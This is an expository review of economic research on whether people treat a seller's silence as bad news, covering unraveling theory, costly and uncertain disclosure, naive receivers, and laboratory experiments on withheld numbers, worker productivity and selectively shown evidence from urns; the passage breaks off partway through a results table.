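# Do people see through silence? Evidence from disclosure experiments and from food labels, hygiene grades and other markets

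## Why silence should count as bad news, and how to measure whether people treat it so

Sellers, job applicants and company managers often know things that other people would like to know. The law commonly forbids them to lie but lets them keep quiet. Economists study such situations as games of verifiable disclosure. A sender knows some fact, called the state, such as the quality of a product. The sender can reveal the state or stay silent but cannot misreport it. A receiver has to judge the state from what the sender reveals. The best-known result in this field, from around 1980, is that receivers should treat silence as very bad news. A receiver who asks why the sender kept quiet should end up assuming the worst, and a sender who foresees this should reveal everything.

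Whether real people reason this way matters for policy. If they do, a ban on lying may be enough, and laws that force sellers to publish calorie counts or inspection grades add little. If they don't, sellers of poor products can profit by keeping quiet.

In an example from VoxEU, a restaurant has received a hygiene grade of B and may choose whether to post it. Restaurants with an A will certainly post theirs, so if the B restaurant stays silent, it groups itself with those graded C or worse. It therefore does better to post too. The same reasoning then applies to restaurants with a C, and economists call this chain unraveling. It depends on the receiver's skepticism, the habit of lowering one's estimate when the sender chooses not to show something.

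### Unraveling with five numbers

In a laboratory game that Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) ran for *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, a computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. One player, the sender, sees the number and either reports it truthfully or reports nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is. The sender earns more the higher the guess is, whatever the number.

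If every sender stays silent, the receiver's best guess is the average of all five numbers, which is 3. A sender with a 5 can do better by reporting it. Once the 5s report, the average of the silent group falls, and senders with a 4 face the same choice.

| Numbers still silent | Best guess on silence | What the highest of them gets by reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
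| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The process stops when only the 1s are still silent. Silence then means 1, and they are indifferent because they get a guess of 1 whether or not they disclose.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the box has no label, buyers should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". By the same logic, a label reading "at least six" means the box holds exactly six. Grossman chose a monopolist whose customers buy from him only once, because such a seller has the most reason to hide things, and in his model even this seller discloses everything.

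Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a short proof for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. Any sender can secure a guess equal to the true number by reporting it, so in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing what they do, no guess falls below the truth. Receivers who infer correctly are also right on average, so every guess must equal the truth. Milgrom called the receiver's attitude "extreme skepticism". If receivers instead guess too high on average when they meet silence, the second step fails, and some senders can get a guess above the truth by hiding their number.

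### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the sender cannot lie. In Grossman's account, a dealer with a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two ounces. A guarantee keeps the dealer honest because the buyer can return a stone that turns out too light. Buyers learn no more from a claim without a guarantee than from silence. The argument does not cover a doctor's boast of being the best in the world, because nobody can check it.

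The argument assumes that disclosure is free. Grossman set aside facts that are expensive or difficult to convey. For example, a patient might need years of medical training to appreciate a doctor's contribution to research on ulcers.

The argument assumes that receivers know the sender has the information, as the apple buyers know that the seller has counted. Milgrom acknowledged that this is a strong assumption, because it means his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested a model in which the buyer cannot tell how many pieces of data the salesman holds, but did not pursue it.

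Receivers know what the sender wants. In the number game, every sender wants a high guess, so the worst case is clearly the lowest number. When a hot sauce maker leaves the strength off the bottle, the worst case is less clear, because some customers want mild sauce and others want it hot. de Meza (1984), in *Private disclosure*, found that even an honest monopolist with no disclosure costs may reveal too little when buyers rank products differently.

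A further condition, which Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) point out in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, is that the receiver must be able to respond to small differences. In one of their examples, quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller profits only from selling a bundle, which the buyer takes if she expects quality of at least 3/4. Suppose all sellers above 1/2 prove only that their quality is above 1/2. Their average quality is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle. A seller at 0.9 already makes the sale and gains nothing by proving more, while a seller at 0.55 makes a sale that full disclosure would have lost. The buyer has made no mistake. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of such games, but no longer the only one, and many real purchases are all-or-nothing in this way.

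### Silence for innocent reasons

Two departures from these assumptions have had the most attention, and each can keep senders quiet even when every receiver reasons perfectly.

One is the cost of testing a product, certifying the result and printing it. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, showed that when disclosure is costly, sellers below some threshold of quality stay silent. Suppose reporting in the number game costs the sender the equivalent of 0.75 points of the receiver's guess. If receivers expect senders with a 1 or a 2 to stay silent, they guess 1.5 when they see no report. A sender with a 2 who reports it gets 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, and so does better by staying silent. The receivers' guess of 1.5 is right on average. Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society and that the government should subsidize sale without disclosure,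 though he warned that this seemed to depend on special features of the model, including the impossibility of lying.

A silent sender may also have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price without harming the business. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* sums up the answer that Dye and later writers modeled, which is that sellers with bad news can pass for sellers with no news. Georgiadis, in *Module 13* of a course on information economics, works out what buyers should pay for a product of undisclosed quality when the seller is only sometimes informed. The price is always above the value of a bad product, because some silent sellers have a good product and cannot prove it.

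A few such senders can change the outcome of the number game. If one sender in five cannot see the number, those senders stay silent whatever it is, and their numbers average 3. If the informed senders with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the average among all silent senders is about 2.08. That is more than the 2 an informed sender would get by reporting a 2, so the informed senders with a 2 stay silent, and again no receiver has made an error.

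Many silent sellers in a market are only weak evidence of naive receivers, meaning receivers who draw no inference from silence. Costs, uninformed sellers and naive buyers can all produce the same pattern, in which good sellers disclose and poor ones do not. Jin and colleagues list other reasons for silence from the theoretical literature. A firm may avoid collecting data so that nobody can ask for it, or may worry that a good report this year will make silence next year harder to explain. Some high-quality firms may deliberately stay silent. Jin and colleagues therefore consider it hard to test in the field what consumers infer from silence. Better evidence has to come from comparing what receivers guess or pay when they meet silence with the truth about the silent senders.

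### When some receivers are naive

In the earlier game, where disclosure is free and every sender is informed, a share *q* of receivers may be naive. When these receivers see silence, they guess 3, the average of all five numbers, as if the sender's choice carried no information. The others guess the true average of the numbers held by senders who stay silent. The sender does not know which kind of receiver they face and earns in proportion to the guess, so only the average guess matters to the sender.

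Suppose the 1s and 2s hide. The skeptical receivers guess 1.5, and the average guess on silence is

3*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) = 1.5 + 1.5*q*.

A sender with a 2 gains by hiding if the average guess exceeds 2, which happens once *q* is above 1/3. A sender with a 3 still reports. Even if the 3s stayed silent too, skeptical receivers would guess 2, and the average guess would be 2 + *q*, which is below 3 unless every receiver is naive. Naive receivers therefore help only senders who are worse than average, since the average guess after silence can't exceed 3.

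Suppose instead that the 2s report and only the 1s hide. The skeptical receivers guess 1 on silence, so the average guess is 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*. A single sender with a 2 gains by going silent only if *q* is above 1/2. Full disclosure by the 2s is therefore stable as long as *q* is below 1/2, and when *q* is between 1/3 and 1/2, either outcome can persist.

| Share of naive receivers | Average guess on silence if the 2s hide | Average guess on silence if the 2s report | What the 2s do |
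|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | Report |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | Either can last |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | Hide |

The overlap arises because each 2 that hides makes silence less damning, and so makes hiding more attractive to the other 2s. With *q* at 0.4, a 2 does better by hiding if more than half of the 2s hide, and by reporting if fewer than half do.

This makes disclosure rates a poor gauge of skepticism in both directions. In a market where a fifth of the receivers are naive, every sender with a 2 reports it, and an onlooker could easily think the receivers more sophisticated than many of them are. Two markets in which 40 percent of receivers are naive can also have quite different disclosure rates. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* presents a related model of share prices, in which managers disclose less when prices do not fully reflect the bad news in a company's silence, because they are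 under less pressure to do so.

The split into naive and skeptical receivers is related to, but simpler than, an idea in *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005). In a cursed equilibrium, people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. For example, a receiver might know that many sellers keep quiet without thinking about which ones. The parameter χ (chi) measures this error, from 0 for none to 1 for complete neglect. A receiver who sees silence guesses χ times the average of all states plus (1 − χ) times the true average among silent senders. If everyone in the number game had a χ of 0.4, and the 1s and 2s hid, everyone would guess 2.1. The average guess would also be 2.1 if 40 percent of receivers were wholly naive and 60 percent made no error, so a sender who cares only about the average guess would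 have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

Eyster and Rabin applied the idea to politicians who will not lie about a past misdeed but may decline to discuss it. In their example, the state can take any value between 0 and 1, the sender wants a low guess, and senders below 1/(1 + χ) reveal themselves. Everyone therefore reveals when χ is 0, and half stay silent when χ is 1. Some senders stay silent whenever χ is above 0. In the number game, a little naivety changes nothing, because the gap between 1 and 2 is too large for it to make a sender with a 2 stay silent.

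Cursed equilibrium fits disclosure imperfectly. Eyster and Rabin noted that the disclosure game falls outside their formal definition, which requires every type of sender to have the same actions available, because a sender with a 2 cannot report a 5. They also thought that people are probably better at interpreting an action they have observed than one they must imagine. Cohen and Li (2022) built a later version of the concept on that distinction, in which players neglect information from hypothetical events but draw inferences from events they observe. It is unclear whether silence counts as an observed event. A blank space on a screen seems to count when the receiver knows that a number could have appeared there, but shoppers may not even notice that a label is missing on a crowded shelf.

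### The share of the warranted discount

To compare cases with different scales, one needs a measure of how much skepticism receivers show relative to how much they should. A natural one is

share of the warranted discount = (prior mean − guess) / (prior mean − true mean among silent senders).

The prior mean is the average state before anyone discloses or stays silent. The numerator is how much receivers mark down a silent sender, and the denominator is how much they should, given the facts. A share of 0 means that receivers ignore silence, 1 means that they judge it correctly, and more than 1 means that they are too suspicious.

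In the model with naive receivers, the measure equals 1 − *q*. Let *m* be the true mean among silent senders. The average guess is 3*q* + *m*(1 − *q*), which is (1 − *q*)(3 − *m*) below 3. Dividing this markdown by the warranted one, 3 − *m*, leaves 1 − *q*. The measure is therefore the same whichever senders hide, which is not true of disclosure rates. With *q* at 0.4, receivers mark down by 0.9 out of a warranted 1.5 if the 2s hide, and by 1.2 out of a warranted 2 if the 2s report. Both ratios are 0.6. For a cursed receiver, the same algebra gives a measure of 1 − χ.

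The denominator uses what senders actually did, although unraveling would put the worst possible state there. The worst case is the right guess only if senders behave as the theory prescribes, and they often do not. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, most senders with a 2 withheld it. When senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, a receiver who guesses 1.5 is right on average. Measured against the worst case of 1, that receiver would look partly naive, having applied only three quarters of the discount. The distortion is larger when some senders have nothing to disclose. In the example with one uninformed sender in five, the correct guess on silence is about 2.08, yet by the worst-case measure a receiver who made that guess would show less than half of the required skepticism.

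In an auction experiment that Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey published in 1989 and Eyster and Rabin reanalyzed, sellers held objects worth 1 to 125 cents, each value equally likely, and could reveal the value to four bidders or conceal it. They concealed 85 of 240. The concealed objects were worth 31 cents on average, and the winning bids for them averaged 39. The average of all possible values was 63 cents, so bidders marked the concealed objects down by 24 cents when 32 were warranted, a share of 0.75. Measured against the worst case of 1 cent instead of the actual average, the share would be 0.39, and the same bidders would seem to have missed most of what concealment implied. Among subjects who had already played more than ten times, concealed objects were worth 23 cents and sold for 27, a share of 0.90. Even these figures probably understate a typical bidder's skepticism, because the winning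 bid is the highest of four and laboratory bidders tend to overbid in this type of auction for unrelated reasons.

To compute the measure, researchers must learn the states that silent senders concealed. This is routine in a laboratory but much harder in a market, where it usually takes a later inspection or a law that requires disclosure. When silent senders are barely worse than average, the ratio's denominator is close to zero, so small errors change the ratio a lot. Researchers who observe purchases instead of guesses must first work out how much of a buyer's response reflects a belief about quality, since a customer who knows that an unlabeled dressing is fatty may buy it anyway.

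## Guessing a number the sender chose not to report

Jin and colleagues had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play the number game 45 times each in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The software formed new anonymous pairs every round. The sender clicked either "report" or "skip", and skipping left the message area on the receiver's screen blank. The instructions made clear that a blank could only mean the sender had chosen not to report.

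Receivers guessed in steps of half a unit. For a secret number *b* and a guess *a*, the two players earned these points:

- Receiver: 110 − 20 × |*b* − *a*|^1.4
- Sender: 110 − 20 × (5 − *a*)^1.4

A receiver earned 110 points for an exact guess and 90 for a guess that was off by one. A sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5, earned 57 if the guess was 3, and lost 29 if it was 1. Participants saw the payoffs in a table, so they didn't need the formulas. They took home $26.60 on average.

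The experiment had three versions. In the first, 114 people had fixed roles as senders or receivers and got no feedback after each round. In the second, 120 people also got no feedback, but the software randomly reassigned roles before every round, so nearly everyone soon played both. In the third, 90 people had randomly reassigned roles and, after each round, saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

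### About 60 percent of the discount

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Random roles, no feedback | Random roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s reported | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 2s reported | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| 3s reported | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| 4s reported | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| 5s reported | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.734 | 1.802 | 1.680 |
| Average guess on a blank | 2.243 | 2.283 | 1.897 |
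| Share of the warranted discount | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The last row is calculated from the published tables by applying the discount measure, with a prior mean of 3, to the two rows above it.

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a unit too high when the sender reported nothing. They lowered their guesses, but only by about three fifths as much as the senders' behavior justified. In the 2021 journal version of the paper, Jin and colleagues write that many receivers are insufficiently skeptical "in the absence of repeated feedback".

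The measure slightly overstates how well these receivers guessed. It compares their guesses with the average hidden number, but the guess that earns the most is a little lower than the average, because the payoff formula penalizes large misses less than a squared penalty would. Jin and colleagues put the ideal guess with fixed roles at about 1.62. The share falls from 0.60 to 0.55 when measured against that benchmark.

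Being somewhat too trusting cost receivers little, however. At the disclosure rates in the fixed-role version, the best available guess was 1.5. A receiver who guessed 2 instead gave up about one point a round on average, or less than half a cent. A receiver who ignored silence and guessed 3 gave up about 21 points, or 8 cents.

Senders also had little to gain from hiding a 2. Jin and colleagues calculate that hiding it was slightly more profitable than reporting it over the experiment as a whole. With fixed roles, receivers guessed 2.24 on average when they saw a blank and 2.20 when they saw a 2, because some guessed higher than the reported number. In the version with feedback, the average guess was only 1.90 for a blank and 2.16 for a reported 2, yet half of the senders with a 2 still hid it.

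### What the players believed

After the 45 rounds, the experimenters asked people what they thought the others had been doing. Senders answered accurately. In the fixed-role version, they estimated that the average guess when a sender reported nothing was 2.27, close to the actual 2.24, although they had never seen any guesses. In all three versions, more than 85 percent of senders' choices matched their stated beliefs, meaning they reported numbers above the guess they expected and hid numbers below it.

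Receivers did worse. They knew that senders hardly ever report a 1, but they thought that senders with a 2 or a 3 report much less often than they do. With fixed roles, receivers estimated that senders disclosed 2s 27 percent of the time, when the actual rate was 42 percent. A receiver who overestimates how often 2s and 3s stay hidden will expect a blank to conceal a higher number than it does. Receivers whose beliefs implied a hidden number one unit higher made guesses about 0.7 higher.

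Wrong beliefs about the 2s explain very little by themselves. The average hidden number is close to 2 anyway, so adding more 2s to the silent group barely changes it. In the fixed-role version, replacing only the true disclosure rate for 2s with the rate receivers believed raises the average hidden number from 1.71 to 1.73. Even if every 3 had stayed hidden as well, the average would have been about 2.12, still below the 2.24 that receivers guessed. So receivers must also have imagined too many hidden 4s and 5s, or guessed higher than their own beliefs warranted. This calculation uses average beliefs, and individuals differed widely. The experimenters also did not pay for accurate answers to the questions about beliefs.

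In the versions with random roles, people who predicted receivers' guesses well as senders were too trusting as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder. A sender with a 2 needs only a rough idea of what people guess when they see a blank. A receiver has to work out what a sender would do with each of the five numbers and then combine the answers into one estimate.

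### Learning from one's own mistakes

The share of the warranted discount, again calculated from the published averages, changed over the course of the experiment.

| Rounds | Fixed roles, no feedback | Random roles, no feedback | Random roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 16–30 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 31–45 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

In the last 15 rounds with feedback, when the sender reported nothing, receivers guessed 1.495 on average, and the hidden number averaged 1.464. By then, receivers had almost entirely stopped overestimating the hidden number.

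Receivers who got feedback seem to have improved by correcting one mistake at a time. After learning that a guess was too high, they lowered their next guess about an unreported number by more than half a unit on average. In the fixed-role version, where receivers did not find out, the drop after an equally mistaken guess was about 0.2. Some drop would occur by chance, since an unusually high guess tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Jin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for middling guesses of 2, 2.5 and 3, and the effect of feedback remained.

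Receivers' beliefs did not improve as much. In the feedback version, they estimated that senders with a 2 disclosed it 32 percent of the time. The true rate was 50 percent over the whole experiment and higher toward the end. This gap was as large as in the other versions. Receivers seem to have learned that a blank usually means a low number, but not how often senders disclose each number. If so, what they learned may not apply in a market where senders behave differently.

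Senders adjusted more slowly than receivers. In the last five rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 1.43 on average when the sender reported nothing, so a sender with a 2 clearly did better by reporting it. A third of the senders with a 2 still said nothing, though only 36 such cases arose in those rounds.

### What did not help

If playing the sender and hiding low numbers helps people see through others who do the same, it helps slowly and much less than feedback does. Over all 45 rounds, the share was 0.60 whether people switched roles or not. The table above shows a rise from 0.48 to 0.69 among those who switched, but their guesses did not fall reliably faster than those of people with fixed roles. The difference was weakly significant in one of Jin and colleagues' two statistical models and not significant in the other.

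Raising the stakes tenfold did little to improve receivers' guesses, which gives no sign that indifference was their main problem. The experimenters ran this test because mistakes had cost receivers so little that they might not have tried hard. People from the fixed-role version played once more, against a computer that repeated a choice another participant had made earlier, and an exact guess now earned $4.40 instead of 44 cents. Receivers' guesses were about 0.7 units away from the best one, compared with 0.8 before, and they lost about the same percentage of what they could have earned. Senders did respond to the higher stakes and cut their losses from 5.5 to 3.4 percent. The test covered only 57 receivers, who made one guess each, and $4.40 is not a large sum.

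Showing people the kind of statistics a consumer agency might publish did not help either. People in both random-role versions saw a table of how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which was enough to work out the average hidden number. They then played five more rounds. The average guess on a blank went from 2.13 before the table to 2.17 after it among people without feedback, and from 1.43 to 1.61 among people with feedback. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were in the wrong direction. With only five rounds before the table and five after, the test could have missed a small benefit. Still, mistaken beliefs about disclosure rates can't have been the only obstacle, because the table corrected them directly. To use the table, receivers also had to see that the withheld numbers were the ones that mattered and work out their average.

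### More numbers, another university, other motives

The result may depend on the coarse scale, since half a unit is a large step when there are only five numbers. Jin and colleagues also ran the version with random roles and no feedback on 84 further people, using numbers from 1 to 10. When the sender reported nothing, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, and the average hidden number was 2.62. The prior mean is now 5.5, so receivers applied 0.72 of the warranted discount. Senders again withheld low numbers, and 59 percent of those with a 3 did not report it.

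At New York University, Jin and colleagues had 212 people play the original five-number version, also with random roles and no feedback. These receivers guessed lower than those at Harvard, 2.08 on average, but the senders also hid lower numbers, 1.63 on average. The receivers therefore overestimated by 0.45, about as much as before, and the share was 0.67. Without feedback, the share has ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 across two universities and two scales.

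Receivers may guess high out of sympathy rather than a mistaken inference, since a sender with a low number loses money if they guess correctly. Some apparently did feel sympathy, because when senders reported a 1, receivers at Harvard guessed between 1.25 and 1.53 on average, against their own interest. To check whether sympathy also raised guesses on a blank, the researchers had 26 of the New York participants guess once more against a computer, with no sender to gain or lose. If sympathy had raised the earlier guesses, the new ones should have been lower, but they were 0.2 higher, a difference well within chance. If anything, this suggests that receivers had been punishing silence.

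A dislike of risk could also raise guesses slightly, because a guess nearer the middle of the scale avoids the worst misses. Jin and colleagues calculate that even a substantial dislike of risk would raise the ideal guess only from 1.62 to 1.67, while actual guesses averaged 2.24. Neither motive seems to explain an error of half a unit.

### When the receiver makes no mistakes

The results so far suggest that senders hide 2s because receivers are too lenient. If that is the only reason, disclosure should be complete once receivers judge silence correctly. In *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) tested a game in which receivers always judge silence correctly. Participants play workers who know their own productivity and can reveal it to employers at a cost. A formula plays the employers. It pays each worker who reveals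 a wage equal to that worker's productivity, minus the cost, and pays each silent worker the average productivity of all the silent workers. On the discount measure, the receiver's share is therefore always 1.

Disclosure was still incomplete. In the main variant, theory predicted that five out of six workers would reveal, but only slightly more than half did. Those who failed to reveal were mostly the less productive workers. People also followed the theory more reliably when it predicted that they would conceal than when it predicted that they would reveal.

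A follow-up experiment shows more precisely what a worker has to work out. In *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) placed people in groups of six with productivities of 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200, which everyone in the group knew. Revealing one's productivity cost 100 points in some groups and 28 in others. The second column below gives the wage a worker receives for staying silent when all more productive workers have revealed and all less productive workers are silent too.

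| Productivity | Wage for silence | Wage for revealing at a cost of 100 | Wage for revealing at a cost of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 483 | 507 | 579 |
| 582 | 458 | 482 | 554 |
| 551 | 427 | 451 | 523 |
| 510 | 386 | 410 | 482 |
| 448 | 324 | 348 | 420 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 172 |

If everyone stays silent, each worker earns 483. When revealing costs 100, only the 607 worker can beat that by revealing. The 582 worker would get 482, one point less than from silence, and so should reveal only if they expect the 607 worker to reveal too. The 551 worker has to count on both of them, and the 448 worker has to trust four other people to follow the same reasoning. When revealing costs 28, the top three workers earn more than 483 by revealing, whatever the others do, and the next two need only foresee that. At either cost, everyone except the 200 worker reveals in equilibrium.

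Benndorf and colleagues also varied whether workers had to anticipate each other's choices. In half of the groups, workers chose without seeing what the others did. In the other half, a display showed everyone's current choice and what each option would pay at that moment. Workers could switch as often as they liked for five minutes, and only their final choice counted. The percentages below exclude the 200s, who never revealed.

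| | Choices hidden from the others | Live display of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 | 55% revealed | 67% revealed |
| Cost of 28 | 78% revealed | 95% revealed |

None of the 11 groups reached the equilibrium when workers could not see each other's choices and revealing cost 100. By comparison, 73 percent of groups reached it when workers could see the choices live and revealing cost 28. With the live display, workers also tended to reveal in the order the theory describes, with the most productive first.

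The researchers explain the pattern with a level-k model, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 players do not think strategically, and players at each higher level respond to those one level below. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 82 percent of people managed at least one step, 45 percent at least three, and only 7 percent five. Using those figures, the model predicts that between 39 and 54 percent of workers will reveal in the hardest condition and between 80 and 96 percent in the easiest. The actual rates were 55 and 95 percent. The model does not specify what level-0 players do, which makes the predicted ranges wide and the close fit less impressive.

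The effect of cost could also simply reflect the size of the reward. As the table of wages shows, a worker whose turn has come gains about 24 points by revealing when the cost is 100, and about 96 when it is 28. The low-cost condition requires fewer steps of reasoning, but it also quadruples the reward for getting them right. The live display is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the rewards. It raised disclosure by a statistically significant 17 percentage points at the low cost, and by 12 points at the high cost, which is not significant. But it doesn't completely isolate foresight, because it also did the workers' arithmetic for them. In every condition, the software set each worker's initial choice to "conceal", so anyone who did nothing counted as concealing.

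The least productive of the workers who were supposed to reveal were right to hide, so not everyone who hid had reasoned badly. In the hardest condition, 8 of the 11 workers with a productivity of 607 revealed, as did 10 of the 582s, 7 of the 551s, 5 of the 510s and none of the 448s. We can calculate that, among colleagues who revealed at these rates, a 448 would earn about 400 by staying silent and only 348 by revealing, while a 510 would earn about 418 by staying silent and 410 by revealing. Workers with a productivity of 551 or more lost money by hiding, and their silence raised the wage for silence enough to make hiding worthwhile for the 510s and 448s.

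A few senders with high numbers who mistakenly stay silent can therefore stop the unraveling, even when the receiver is fully skeptical. This is another reason not to judge receivers by disclosure rates.

Human employers, when they replace the formula, can discourage disclosure in another way. Benndorf (2018) had participants act as employers and bid for workers, and found that the behavior of both sides reduced disclosure. Workers were reluctant to reveal. *Privacy and Economics*, Benndorf's dissertation, which contains an earlier account of the experiment, reports that employers also bid less competitively for workers who had revealed, so fewer workers had reason to reveal. The discount measure does not capture this problem because it covers only how receivers respond to silence. There is a hint of the same problem in the number game, where fixed-role receivers who saw a 5 on their screens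 guessed 4.71 on average.

### Students and secret numbers

Most participants in these experiments were students, and students at Harvard or New York University are probably better than the typical shopper at working out an average. Receivers in the number game also have none of the doubts that shoppers may have about what a seller knows, what disclosure costs and what the seller wants. If people apply only 60 percent of the discount under these conditions, they might well apply less in a supermarket.

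On the other hand, a buyer of a house or a used car has far more at stake than the few cents in the experiment, can question the seller, and can get advice from people who have bought before. A game about secret numbers also may not evoke the suspicion that participants have learned to feel toward car dealers. Wording alone can change behavior. In the 2015 experiment by Benndorf and colleagues, the main variant told workers that their private information concerned their health, and about ten percentage points more workers revealed it when it was described differently. Jin and colleagues caution against applying the size of their effects to any particular market.

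The effect of feedback probably depends on the product. Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better for qualities that people discover soon after they buy something, such as whether a cereal is crunchy or a T-shirt keeps its color. Someone who eats a salad doesn't find out how much fat was in the dressing, and a diner who feels fine the next morning has learned very little about how clean the restaurant's kitchen is.

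## Judging evidence picked from a larger pool

In the number game, each sender had one fact and could report it or withhold it. Many real senders have far more evidence than they can show. A mutual fund company can advertise its best performers and leave out the rest, and a defense lawyer decides which evidence to present in court. Everything these senders show may be true, and nothing may seem to be missing, but receivers should still discount it because the sender picked it from a larger pool. Economists call the mistake of treating selected evidence as a random sample selection neglect.

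*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) gives the example of Opower, an energy conservation program whose sponsor chose the first 10 sites for randomized trials. Results at those sites significantly overstated the program's average effect at the next 101 sites.

### What one letter from an urn means

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared hiding evidence with selecting it. Their 414 participants were students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The urns held balls with letters on them, in these proportions:

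| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red urn | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow urn | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the color of the urn and the letters on *N* balls drawn at random from it. The sender could show the receiver up to *K* of those letters but could not invent any. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher this guess was, and the receiver was more likely to win a prize the closer it came to the truth.

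*K* was 1 or 3, and *N* was 10, 50 or equal to *K*, which made six versions. Each student played only one version, in a fixed role for 30 rounds, and both players knew *N* and *K*. When *N* equals *K*, senders can hide a bad letter but can't replace it with a better one, whereas with 10 or 50 balls they usually can.

Suppose the sender may show one letter and shows an A. If the sender drew only one ball, the chance of an A is 45 percent from a red urn and 10 percent from a yellow urn, so the probability that the urn is red is 45/(45 + 10), or 0.82.

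A sender who draws ten balls and always shows the best one will show an A if at least one of the ten is an A. This happens 99.7 percent of the time with a red urn (1 − 0.55^10) and 65 percent of the time with a yellow one (1 − 0.9^10), so the probability of red after seeing an A is only 0.60. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn yields at least one A 99.5 percent of the time, so seeing an A is almost no evidence of the urn's color.

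The same reasoning gives the correct guess for other messages, as long as every sender shows the best letters available.

| Balls drawn | One slot, an A | One slot, a B | Three slots, three As |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as slots | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

A naive receiver would give the answers in the first row however many balls the sender had drawn.

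Selection can also make evidence more informative, as the column for a B shows. A sender who shows a B after drawing ten balls evidently had no A, and ten draws from a red urn almost always include one. A larger pool makes a good letter weaker evidence for a red urn and a mediocre letter stronger evidence against one, so the receiver can learn more or less overall. Farina and colleagues measure how much the receiver learns by the correlation between the guess and the true color. With three slots, theory predicts a correlation of 0.69 when the sender draws 3 balls, 0.84 with 10 and 0.22 with 50.

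### Senders who would rather not mislead

Most senders picked the letters that favored them. Farina and colleagues analyzed only the last 15 rounds, when people had had time to learn the game. In those rounds, 56 percent of senders showed the best available letters at least four times out of five. When the pool was no larger than the number of slots, senders withheld letters by leaving about a third of the slots empty. When the pool held 10 or 50 balls, they left no more than 5 percent empty.

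The researchers sorted senders into three groups by how closely their letters matched the best available, separately for red and yellow urns. With three slots and 50 balls, 71 percent of senders showed their best letters whatever the urn's color. Another 17 percent did so when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they held back their good letters and often showed their worst. The remaining 11 percent followed no clear pattern.

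Farina and colleagues call the 17 percent "deception averse". These senders could not lie, and they also avoided misleading people with true evidence. They earned 51 points a round on average, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best letters, a difference of about 17 cents. With three slots and 10 balls, 9 percent of senders fell into this group and gave up about twice as much. The same reluctance to mislead may explain why a few senders in the number game reported a 1.

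Ispano, in *Selective disclosure*, a separate study that the 2026 paper absorbed, also found that senders select imperfectly and withhold some favorable evidence.

Honest senders change what receivers ought to infer. Suppose one sender in six refuses to show an A from a yellow urn. With one slot and 50 balls, the probability that the urn is red after an A is then 0.55 instead of 0.50. Farina and colleagues therefore compare receivers' guesses with the best guess given how senders actually behaved, which here is the share of times each message came from a red urn.

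The difference is large in some versions. With one slot and 50 balls, theory predicts that an ideal receiver's guesses would correlate at only 0.06 with the true color. Given what senders actually showed, an ideal receiver could have reached 0.38.

### About two thirds of the adjustment

Receivers understood that good evidence is less convincing when it is picked from a larger pool, but they didn't adjust enough. With one slot and one ball, they guessed 0.82 on average when they saw an A, which is exactly what the proportions in the urns imply. With 50 balls, they guessed 0.64. If every sender had shown the best letter, the correct guess would have been 0.50, and receivers would have lowered their guess by 56 percent of the correct amount. Based on the regression that Farina and colleagues fitted to senders' actual behavior, the correct guess was about 0.55, so receivers lowered theirs by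 about two thirds of the correct amount.

The regression covers all the messages and estimates how much guesses fall when a message's average grade stays the same but the pool grows. Grades run from 4 for an A down to 1 for a D or an empty slot. The falls below are in percentage points, relative to the version in which the pool is no larger than the number of slots. The last column is calculated from the other two.

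| | Actual fall | Warranted fall | Share of the warranted adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slot, 10 balls | 18.7 | 29.2 | 0.64 |
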